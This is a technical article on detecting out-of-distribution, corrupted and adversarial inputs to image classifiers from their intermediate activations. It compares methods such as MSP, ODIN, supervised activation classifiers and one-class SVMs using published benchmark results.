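# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a neural network's intermediate activations

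## What the detector has to decide and what it can read

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that don't come from the same distribution as a neural network's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Many detectors keep the classifier frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed, and add a calculation that labels each input as ID or OOD.

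A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has two possible answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it will still output one of them when given a photograph of an airplane, and may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Part of the cause is the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores (its logits) into probabilities that add up to one across the known classes, leaving none for "neither". The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead becomes near-certainty. For example, a logit of 6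 for cat and 1 for dog gives cat a probability of 99.3%.

### Five kinds of troublesome input

New classes are only one source of trouble. A classifier in use may meet any of these:

1. A new class, such as the airplane.
2. A known class under changed conditions: a dog at night, a cartoon dog, an X-ray from another hospital's machine.
3. A corrupted input, such as a photograph of a dog with heavy blur or sensor noise.
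4. An adversarial input, which somebody has altered by small, calculated changes to the pixels in order to force a wrong prediction.
5. An ordinary input that the network gets wrong: a clear photograph of a dog, much like those in the training set, that comes out as "cat".

A classifier can make many errors even on the kind of inputs it was trained on. The one that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, misclassified 20.7% of the test images.

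Most authors describe the first four as semantic shift or covariate shift, while an ordinary error involves no shift. Semantic shift means that the input shows a class absent from training. Covariate shift means that the distribution of images $P(x)$ differs between training and use, but the relation between image and label, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. Changed conditions and corruptions are both covariate shifts, and Yang and colleagues' survey also includes adversarial inputs in this category.

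*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent. For a driving system trained on daytime images with no class for bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift, nightfall is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

The line between semantic and covariate shift is less firm than the definitions suggest. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is just an unfamiliar kind of animal. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines the two shifts by spatial frequency. A semantic shift changes the coarse, low-frequency content of images, and a covariate shift changes the fine detail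 that accompanies a given coarse content. This definition can be checked on the pixels, but a uniform darkening, which most people would call a covariate shift, doesn't fit it because it changes the coarse content.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of about 40 detection methods. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, it counts other photographs of specific objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. It could not sort test sets by content in this way for ImageNet-1K, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, so it calls the sets on which existing detectors did worse near and those on which they did better far. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony,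 Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies apply the terms differently, and questions their underlying assumption that greater similarity always makes detection harder.

### Which of the five count as abnormal

Researchers disagree about which of these inputs a detector should flag. In what Yang and colleagues call new-class detection in *ImageNet-OOD*, an image is normal if its true label is a training class, regardless of its condition or whether the classifier gets it right. In failure detection, an image is normal if the classifier labels it correctly and abnormal otherwise, so the same blurry photo of a dog can be normal for one network and abnormal for another.

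Covariate shift causes most of the difficulty. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) lists three ways researchers treat covariate-shifted images. Some count them all as ID, some count them all as OOD, and others split them, for instance by the model's own predictions. Zhang and colleagues count them all as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog and a classifier should label it as one. Anthony and colleagues, working with photographs of skin lesions, count an image as OOD if it contains ink marks or a colour chart, even though these don't affect whether the lesion is benign or malignant.

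Both choices are defensible. Yang and colleagues suggest in their survey that the detector should catch inputs outside the range over which the model is meant to generalise. An everyday photo classifier ought to cope with blur, whereas a diagnostic system may do better to reject anything that differs from its training conditions. This seems the right criterion, but it makes the definition depend on the application, so a good result under one definition is weak evidence about performance under another. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial inputs to a separate paper, so their baseline's strong results don't show whether it can detect deliberate attacks.

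### Three places to read

Suppose the cat-dog classifier is a ResNet-50, a widely used network with about fifty layers, and the airplane photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The first layer turns these into new numbers, its activations, which mostly reflect edges and patches of colour. Each later layer works on the activations of earlier ones and responds to larger and more specific patterns. The penultimate layer outputs 2,048 numbers. The final layer reduces them to two class scores, called logits, and the softmax turns those into two probabilities.

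A detector can read this process at the start, in the middle or at the end. An input-level detector judges the photograph itself, usually with a separate model, for example one that tries to reconstruct the image and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. An activation-based detector reads what the frozen network computed at one or more layers. An output-based detector uses only the logits or probabilities. The boundaries vary between papers: Anthony and colleagues group detectors that use the penultimate layer with those that use the output, and reserve "feature-based" for methods that work on hidden layers, while Li and colleagues apply "feature-based" mainly to the penultimate layer. ("Features" and "activations" mean the same thing.)

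Where the detector reads from matters because each layer of the network can lose information about the input but cannot add any. The logits are a function of the penultimate activations, so if an airplane and a cat produce the same penultimate activations, no output-based detector can separate them. Likewise, a detector that reads activations cannot separate two images that differ in their pixels but produce the same activations. However, the pixels also contain much that is irrelevant to the classifier's task, and a detector that reads them must handle all of it.

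### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector reduces whatever it reads to one number, the anomaly score, and flags the input if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more abnormal inputs but raises more false alarms. Many papers instead use a normality score, which differs only in that lower values indicate more abnormal inputs.

Two measures are common in the literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, which many papers write as 50% and 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs.

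Suppose ten normal images have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 15, and ten abnormal ones have scores of 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. There are 100 ways to pair a normal image with an abnormal one. The abnormal image at 9 outscores eight normal images, those at 11, 12, 13 and 14 outscore nine each, and the remaining five outscore all ten. The abnormal image therefore scores higher in 8 + 36 + 50 = 94 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.94.

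For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the normal images. With only ten normal images, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold must lie just above 15, the score of the one odd normal image. Five abnormal images fall below that threshold, so FPR95 is 50% despite the excellent AUROC. If the operator were content to accept nine normal images out of ten, the threshold could drop to just above 10 and only one abnormal image would pass.

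Papers also differ in which group they treat as "positive", and this changes FPR95. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats normal images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal images flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, that threshold is 9, two normal images score above it, and FPR95 is 20% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same either way.

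Neither number accounts for how rare abnormal inputs are. If one input in a thousand is abnormal, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs and catches every abnormal one will still raise about fifty false alarms for each abnormal input.

### Two output-based baselines

The oldest detector in common use needs no training. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class, and treated a low value as a sign that the input was out-of-distribution. Their digit classifier assigned 91% to noise, but it tended to give real digits even higher values, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was 90%. A network's confidence can therefore be badly inflated and still rank inputs usefully. The method did worse when the out-of-distribution inputs were closer to the training data. With a text classifier trained on fifteen newsgroups and tested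 against five others, the AUROC was 75%.

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues published a year later, makes two changes. It divides the logits $f_i(x)$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$S_i(x;T)=\frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

At a high temperature, such as 1,000, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the small differences that remain reflect how far the top logit is above the average. ODIN also shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the top probability, then runs the altered image through the network. Liang and colleagues found that this change tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images. On a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. MSP's AUROC in that test was already 95.3%, so the gap between AUROC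 and FPR95 occurs in real results as well as in invented examples.

ODIN's improvement over MSP has not held up well. Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the size of the nudge on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set, which assumes that the designer has samples of the inputs the detector is meant to catch. Zhang and colleagues tuned on OOD images whose classes did not appear in the test, and they dropped the resized image sets from the ODIN experiments because visible artefacts made them too easy. On their CIFAR-10 benchmark, ODIN scored below MSP, with a near-OOD AUROC of 82.87% against 88.03%. On ImageNet-1K, it scored higher than MSP on far-OOD images (89.47% against 85.23%) and slightly lower on near-OOD ones.

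The definition of abnormal can also change which detector performs better. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues compared MSP with the maximum logit, the largest raw class score, over 13 networks. The maximum logit was better at detecting new classes (80.5% to 79.8%), while MSP was better at detecting failures (86.9% to 84.1%). The two methods ranked the new-class images almost identically, but the maximum logit gave more normal-looking scores to ordinary ImageNet images that the network had misclassified. Those scores are correct if the detector is meant to find new classes, but wrong if it is meant to find failures.

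A detector meant for new classes may also respond to covariate shift, a change in how images look that leaves their class the same. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that existing detectors rely on this shift, which works as long as the OOD test images also differ from the training data in style or texture. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of known classes to the normal side of their ImageNet-1K test, most detectors lost more than 10% of their near-OOD AUROC. *ImageNet-OOD* gives an example using a photograph of an ostrich. ViM, a detector that combines penultimate activations with logits, ranked the original as more normal than 99% of the new-class images. After the researchers zoomed in, ViM ranked it above only 61.6% of them, although the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence.

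### Resemblance and agreement

Activations allow two tests. A resemblance test checks whether the activations at a layer look like those that training images produce there. A common version measures the distance from the new input's activations to the centre of the nearest training class. An agreement test, or consistency check, compares the class that the activations at one layer point to with the classes indicated by other layers and the final prediction.

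An input can pass the resemblance test and fail the agreement test, or the reverse. Suppose an image's activations resemble those of training dogs halfway through the network, but its penultimate activations resemble those of training cats and the network predicts "cat". Each layer's activations look ordinary, but the layers disagree on the class. Now suppose a new camera shifts a cat photo's activations away from the training data at every layer, but the nearest class is always "cat". This photo fails on resemblance and passes on agreement, and the prediction is correct. Ordinary errors are by definition made on inputs from the training distribution, so there is little reason to expect a resemblance test to flag them, but a conflict between layers might reveal one.

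Neither resemblance nor agreement establishes which distribution an input came from. Li and colleagues object to resemblance because being far from the training features is not the same as coming from a different distribution, and because training doesn't push a network to learn features that its own classes don't require. They similarly object that output-based detectors measure uncertainty about which known label to assign. The objection is logically sound, although the results for MSP show that an imperfect substitute can still sort many inputs correctly. It also applies to agreement. If the airplane activates cat features from the middle layers to the last, it will resemble the training data and the layers will agree, and only the pixels will still show an airplane.

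## Training a classifier on activations with examples of bad inputs

An activation-based detector can be built as an ordinary classifier. The designer collects inputs that the network should handle and inputs that it shouldn't, records the activations they produce, and trains a small second classifier to tell the two groups apart. The chosen examples determine what counts as abnormal. Detectors of this type score very well on new inputs of the kinds in their training set but perform inconsistently on other kinds.

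### The procedure

For the cat-dog ResNet-50, the steps are as follows.

1. Freeze the network, so that its predictions stay exactly as they were.
2. Gather images from outside the network's own training set. Label the normal ones 0 and the bad ones 1.
3. Run each image through the network and save the activations at one or more layers.
4. Shrink them. The third of ResNet-50's four main stages outputs 1,024 grids of 14 by 14 numbers, or 200,704 numbers per image. Replacing each grid by its average, a form of pooling, leaves 1,024.
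5. Train a binary classifier, the detector, to predict the label from the shortened list.
6. Score some more normal images, which no earlier step has touched, and set the threshold so that the detector flags an acceptable share of them.

Step 2 can lower the network's accuracy because it requires holding back images the network could have trained on. A network makes few mistakes on its training images, so their activations make it look more reliable than it is in normal use. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, trained their classifier on only 30,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and kept the rest for training and tuning the detector. The classifier's accuracy was 90.4%, compared with a reported 92.5% for the same design trained on the full set.

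In step 5, the detector outputs a probability $p_i$ that image $i$ is bad. The usual training objective is the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label and $N$ is the number of images. A bad image with $p_i=0.9$ adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with $p_i=0.1$ adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. Training adjusts the detector's weights to lower the average loss.

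Designers often train on equal numbers of normal and bad images, so $p_i$ is not the probability that an input in real use is bad. A well-calibrated output of 0.9 means that activations like these were nine times as common among the bad training images as among the normal ones. If only one input in a thousand is bad in real use, an input with this output has about a 0.9% chance of being bad. Designers therefore set the threshold using held-out normal images rather than fixing it at 0.5. This controls the false-alarm rate as long as normal inputs keep resembling those images. No comparable method controls the share of bad inputs caught, because that depends on which bad inputs occur.

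A detector doesn't have to be trained on examples of bad inputs. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) list eight defences against adversarial images and mark only three as using adversarial examples in training. They describe such detectors in a common scheme, with a detector at one or more layers, a combiner if there are several, and a threshold.

### A subnetwork for adversarial images

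Adversarial images suit the supervised approach because the designer can generate as many as needed. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 to 91.3% accuracy and froze it. They then made an adversarial copy of each of the 45,000 training images and trained a detector on the originals and copies with cross-entropy loss. The detector is a small convolutional network that branches off one layer of the classifier. The ImageNet version averages its feature maps only after five convolutional layers, so it can respond to local patterns that pooling at the start would blur.

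The bad inputs came from three attacks. The fast method changes every pixel once, by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. The iterative method takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. DeepFool approximates the boundaries between classes as flat surfaces and moves the image towards the nearest one until the predicted label changes. The iterative method and DeepFool each had two versions, one measuring the change to the image by the largest shift in any pixel ($\ell_\infty$) and the other by its Euclidean length ($\ell_2$).

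Half the test images were adversarial, so guessing would score 50%. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 10%. People could not see the changes these attacks made to the images.

The classifier detected the fast and iterative attacks best when attached to a middle layer, where the features had become more abstract but the activation grids still had their full spatial resolution. It detected DeepFool best from a later layer.

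Metzen and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie slightly away from natural ones, in the direction of a nearby class boundary, and that a detector can learn those directions if the attack picks among them consistently. A detector should then transfer to a new attack only if that attack picks directions in a similar way. They tested this by training a detector on one attack and testing it on the others. The table gives the detector's accuracy on ten ImageNet classes, with a different classifier, VGG16.

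| Trained on | Fast | Iterative $\ell_\infty$ | Iterative $\ell_2$ | DeepFool $\ell_2$ | DeepFool $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative $\ell_\infty$ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative $\ell_2$ | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool $\ell_2$ | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool $\ell_\infty$ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

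On ImageNet, the two detectors trained on DeepFool stayed above 80% on every attack, while the detector trained on the $\ell_2$ version of the iterative attack fell from 90% to 61% on the $\ell_\infty$ version. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, detectors transferred well between the two versions of an attack. The iterative detectors also did fairly well on DeepFool, but the DeepFool detectors did poorly on other attacks. Metzen and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. But DeepFool was among the stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, so its detectors' poor transfer there doesn't fit this rule. A designer with only the CIFAR-10 results would have picked the wrong attack to train on for ImageNet.

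The strength of the training examples also matters within a single attack. A detector trained on faint changes usually caught larger ones, but one trained on large changes tended to miss faint ones. ImageNet was an exception. A detector trained there on the faintest $\ell_2$ iterative changes never did better than chance, while one trained on changes three times as large caught the faint ones with 78% accuracy. The activations evidently contained the information needed to detect the faint changes, but training on them didn't produce a detector that used it.

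These attacks all target the classifier alone. An attacker who can also compute the detector's gradients can bring this detector close to chance.

### One linear classifier for four kinds of failure

In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard used one detector for four kinds of bad input: corrupted photographs, images from other datasets, adversarial images and ordinary images that the network misclassified. They used the failure-detection definition, so the normal group contained only images that the frozen network classified correctly, and the bad group contained only inputs that it got wrong.

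For each image, they combine the penultimate activations with the softmax probabilities, which they sort from highest to lowest. Sorting discards which class each probability belongs to but keeps the shape of the distribution, such as whether one class dominates or two are close. Their CIFAR-10 network has 2,048 penultimate activations and 10 classes, so this gives 2,058 numbers per image. The detector is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups with a flat boundary. It computes a weighted sum of the 2,058 numbers. Instead of minimizing cross-entropy, training picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on each side.

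Gorbett and Blanchard compared the SVM with the MSP baseline and with Outlier Exposure. Outlier Exposure retrains the classifier itself, using a large collection of outside images, so that it spreads its probability evenly across the classes when an image belongs to none of them. They also fitted an SVM to the activations of the network retrained in this way. For CIFAR-10 the AUROCs were:

| Bad inputs | MSP | Outlier Exposure | SVM, frozen network | SVM, Outlier Exposure network |
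|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.939 | 0.935 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.925 | 0.992 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.954 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Corrupted images | 0.945 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.975 |
| Fast method | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner $\ell_2$ | 0.982 | 0.752 | 0.991 | 0.891 |
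| Carlini–Wagner $\ell_\infty$ | 0.916 | 0.817 | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.999 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All together | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.969 | 0.973 |

The Carlini–Wagner attacks search for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar to Metzen and colleagues' iterative method. Gorbett and Blanchard trained a separate SVM for each row except the last, using that row's kind of input.

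The paper's headline AUROCs, for all kinds of bad inputs together, are 0.973 on CIFAR-10, 0.957 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.941 on ImageNet. The first two come from networks retrained with Outlier Exposure. On ordinary frozen networks, the SVM scored 0.969 on CIFAR-10 and 0.931 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.925 and 0.886 for MSP. The ImageNet figure comes from an ordinary network, on which MSP scored 0.881. (The abstract gives 0.941 as the AUROC, but the ImageNet table lists it under a different measure, apparently because the column headings are swapped.) At a threshold that caught 95% of the bad ImageNet inputs, the SVM wrongly flagged 27.7% of the good ones and MSP flagged 47.2% (FPR95 with bad inputs as the positive group).

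The comparison gives the SVM an advantage because it was trained on examples of every kind of bad input in the test. MSP used no such examples. Outlier Exposure used only realistic images from outside the training classes, which may explain why it did so badly on the Carlini–Wagner attacks.

The gains are also uneven. For ordinary mistakes, the SVM barely beat MSP on CIFAR-10, scored below it on Tiny ImageNet (0.847 against 0.860) and was clearly better only on ImageNet (0.898 against 0.853). The misclassified images come from the same source as the normal ones, so the SVM has no difference in source or processing to exploit. On corrupted ImageNet photographs it scored 1.0, but the normal group contained no corrupted photographs, so it could have reached that score by detecting the corruption, whether or not the network had failed. Gorbett and Blanchard partly address this with an SVM trained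 on CIFAR-10 to separate corrupted images the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. Its AUROC was 0.956, so the activations carry some information about failure itself.

The activations also carry information that the network's confidence lacks. Among CIFAR-10 images to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999, MSP barely separated good inputs from bad ones (0.513), while the SVM scored 0.922. Gorbett and Blanchard left PGD images out of that test. Most of the bad inputs lowered the network's confidence, but PGD images raised it to nearly 100% on average, higher than for correctly classified images. The joint detector missed the PGD images, and Gorbett and Blanchard concede that PGD needs its own model.

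### Predicting mistakes from the layers

A detector can also be trained using only labels for whether the network answered each input correctly. DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019), in *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, trained a second network to predict whether the first would be correct on a given input, using either the final output or the output of one intermediate layer. The second network's accuracy was between 65% and 85% across a range of tasks and networks. Intermediate layers therefore contain some information about whether the network will make a mistake, but it is hard to tell how much from accuracy alone, because a detector that always predicts "correct" is 80% accurate if the network is right 80% of the time.

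Chen and colleagues measured the same ability by AUROC. They fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer of a frozen CIFAR-10 network to predict the image's class from that layer's activations alone. Another model then used the outputs of all 17 probes to predict whether the network's answer was right. With clean training data, the best version scored 0.91, the same as MSP. When the researchers gave 30% of the training images a wrong label, which damaged both the network and the detector's training data, MSP fell to 0.74 and the probe-based model only to 0.88. A similar model that used only the network's final probabilities scored 0.80, so most of the advantage over MSP came from using the layers' activations.

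They then added images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are not in CIFAR-10, to the test. The detector had trained only on successes and failures with CIFAR-10 images, so it had never seen the new classes. It scored 0.89 with clean labels, again level with MSP, and 0.84 with noisy labels, where MSP scored 0.72. What it had learned about mistakes carried over to new classes, but it beat MSP only when the labels were noisy.

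*MetaErr* (2026) uses the same right-or-wrong record to train a separate network on the images themselves, with no access to the base network's layers. This input-level detector suits a designer who can see a model's predictions but not its internals.

### Kinds of bad input that were missing from training

Gorbett and Blanchard's main results come from five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, train the SVM on four, test it on the fifth and rotate. Testing on held-out data keeps simple memorisation from inflating the score. Memorisation is a real danger here because their CIFAR-10 network made only 475 mistakes on the test images, and a flat boundary in 2,058 dimensions can separate 475 bad images from 475 good ones under almost any labelling. But each fold contains the same kinds of bad input, so a high score shows that the SVM can recognise new blurred photographs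 after training on others, not how it would treat a kind of fault missing from the training data.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, treats scores from mixed folds as an upper bound. To estimate performance in use, it leaves one of seven attack families out of training entirely, along with the harmless sessions recorded on the same machines as those attacks. Leaving out those sessions should stop a detector from scoring well by recognising the machine. For images, the equivalent would be to hold out everything from a particular camera or dataset.

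Gorbett and Blanchard met the main requirement in one experiment by testing the SVM on a kind of bad input left out of its training. They trained it on three of four sets of bad CIFAR-10 inputs and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each set in turn. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to 0.987 for house numbers, from 0.998 to 0.952 for corrupted images, and from 0.999 to 0.822 for the fast attack. For ordinary mistakes it was 0.863, which they describe as similar to before, although an SVM trained on mistakes had scored 0.939.

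They conclude that the method generalises but loses some accuracy. In the main experiments, MSP scored 0.954 on house numbers, 0.945 on corrupted images, 0.830 on the fast attack and 0.930 on ordinary mistakes. The test samples may differ a little between the experiments, but on kinds of input it wasn't trained on, the SVM is clearly ahead of MSP only on house numbers, roughly level on corrupted images and the fast attack, and well behind on ordinary mistakes. Most of its advantage came from training on examples of the kinds of input it was tested on.

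Another of their experiments, which trained SVMs to tell one kind of bad input from another, suggests why. The SVMs separated corrupted images from fast-method images with an AUROC of 0.981, and separated ordinary mistakes perfectly from three other kinds. With MSP in place of the activations, the scores were between 0.52 and 0.68. This suggests that each kind of bad input occupies its own region of activation space, so a boundary learned from three kinds may not put a fourth on the correct side.

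Li and colleagues argue that only a few of a layer's dimensions help separate normal inputs from abnormal ones, and that normal data alone generally can't show which. This is a fair reason to train on bad examples, but the dimensions that help detect an adversarial change needn't be the ones that help detect an unfamiliar object, such as an airplane.

The classic test of this problem is *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018), which tuned each detector on a normal dataset and one set of outliers, then tested it on outliers from a third dataset, across 308 combinations of datasets. A binary classifier trained on the images was nearly perfect at separating the two datasets it had trained on, but its average accuracy on the third was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. That classifier read pixels rather than another network's activations,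 so the size of the drop may differ for a classifier trained on activations. The more freedom a method had to adapt to its training outliers, the more testing on the same two datasets overstated its accuracy, and this pattern probably does carry over to activations. ODIN, which has only a temperature, a pixel shift and a threshold to tune, did best on the larger and more varied images, though even its average accuracy was below 80%.

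This suggests giving the detector less information. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, trained a classifier on softmax probabilities alone, with photographs of food as the only bad examples, and tested it on six other datasets. Its average AUROC over five networks was 0.92, compared with 0.85 for MSP. They explain that the softmax outputs of normal images form a tight cluster for each class, while those of various sorts of unfamiliar images fall between the clusters, so a classifier trained on food photographs can also detect images of house numbers.

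Most of the average gain, however, comes from one network, trained to recognise 196 models of car, on which the trained detector scored 0.99 and MSP 0.66. Over the other four networks, the detector averaged 0.91 and MSP about 0.90. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, the detector scored 0.70 and MSP 0.84. As training examples, food photographs are evidently a poor substitute for unfamiliar objects that look much like the familiar ones.

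Results from 2025 and 2026 are just as mixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, report the best transfer. They adapted CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to recognise adversarially altered photographs of faces. The detector uses CLIP's features, not those of the network under attack. They trained it on one of eight attacks at a time and tested it on all eight, and accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 99.95%. Accuracy was lowest when they trained on the fast method and tested on an attack called TIPIM. Macro-F1, which gives the clean and altered groups equal weight, was 84.4% for that pair. All eight attacks follow the classifier's gradient, and several are refinements of the fast method, so transfer between them is an easier test than transfer from corrupted photographs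 to adversarial ones.

*NeuroTrace* (2026) detects adversarial images from graphs of a network's inference process. It trains one version of its detector on a mixture of attacks, but does not call that version attack-agnostic because every attack in the test also appears in training. For a stricter test, it trains on attacks that use the network's internals and tests on attacks that don't, then does the reverse.

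The worst recent figures come from outside image recognition. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests detectors that classify computer-network traffic directly, without reading another model's activations. It leaves one family of attacks out of training at a time and sets each threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic. The neural detectors caught about 4% of denial-of-service traffic when that family was left out, although ensembles of decision trees did detect it. Results also depended heavily on the random seed. One neural detector caught 88.2% of unfamiliar botnet traffic in one training run and none in the four others, which differed only in their seed. A designer could therefore learn very little from a single run.

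The same study also tested detectors trained only on harmless traffic, which therefore can't overfit to known attacks. At the same false-alarm rate, they did worse on average than the supervised detectors. An isolation forest, which scores a record by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest, caught 10.5% of the attacks. An autoencoder, which scores a record by its reconstruction error, caught 4.6%. Their AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90 respectively, so the attacks tended to look more unusual than harmless traffic. But to raise an alarm, an attack had to look more unusual than 99% of harmless traffic, and much of that traffic is itself unusual.

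## Training a detector without real examples of bad inputs

Training a detector on known bad inputs helps it mainly with similar ones, but the inputs that cause the most trouble are often ones nobody collected in advance. For example, a factory may have thousands of photographs of good parts and only a handful of cracked parts, and next year's parts may fail in a new way.

Normal examples alone don't determine where the boundary should lie, because a detector that accepts every input classifies all the normal ones correctly. The designer also has to make an assumption about what lies outside the boundary. One option is to assume that normal activations occupy a compact region and fit a tight boundary around it, as a one-class classifier does. The other is to create artificial bad examples and train an ordinary classifier to distinguish them from the normal ones.

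### Fitting a boundary around normal activations

The one-class support vector machine is a common choice for the first approach. Let $x_i$ be the list of activations that training image $i$ produces at one layer. The SVM measures the similarity of two lists with a kernel, often $k(a,b)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2)$, which equals 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This kernel is also the dot product of two vectors, $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(b)$, in a much larger space. In that space the SVM looks for a flat boundary that separates the training images from the origin:

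$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin and up against the data, which shrinks the accepted region. The third term adds a penalty $\xi_i$ for every training image left outside. The designer sets $\nu$, the maximum share of training images that may fall outside. In the original activation space, the flat boundary becomes curved and can wrap around the data. A new image's score is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images on or beyond the boundary, minus $\rho$. A low score means that the new image resembles none of them closely.

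Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, fitted a one-class SVM to the activations of frozen image classifiers. They argue against using the penultimate layer because training separates the classes there. Normal images then form a cluster for each class, and the detector has to distinguish unfamiliar images from every cluster. At an earlier layer, normal images form a single group, which is easier to enclose. They shortened the list of activations by averaging the absolute values in each channel. They set $\nu$ to 0.001, so at most 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images may fall outside the SVM's boundary.

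To choose a layer, they fit an SVM at each one, set its threshold to accept 95% of normal test images, and measure how many images from an OOD dataset it also accepts. They use the layer with the lowest error. Fitting the SVM requires no OOD samples, but choosing the layer does, although the abstract states that the method doesn't need them. They chose the layer using Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, for the digit classifier and TinyImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers, and both sets also appear in the final tests.

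The choice may not have depended much on the OOD set. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer came out best with each of four OOD sets. The FPR95 values for that network, in per cent, were:

| OOD images | MSP | ODIN | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 36.15 | 19.88 | 7.93 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 27.83 | 8.72 | 2.49 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 29.98 | 9.95 | 7.38 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 21.17 | 9.75 | 4.44 |

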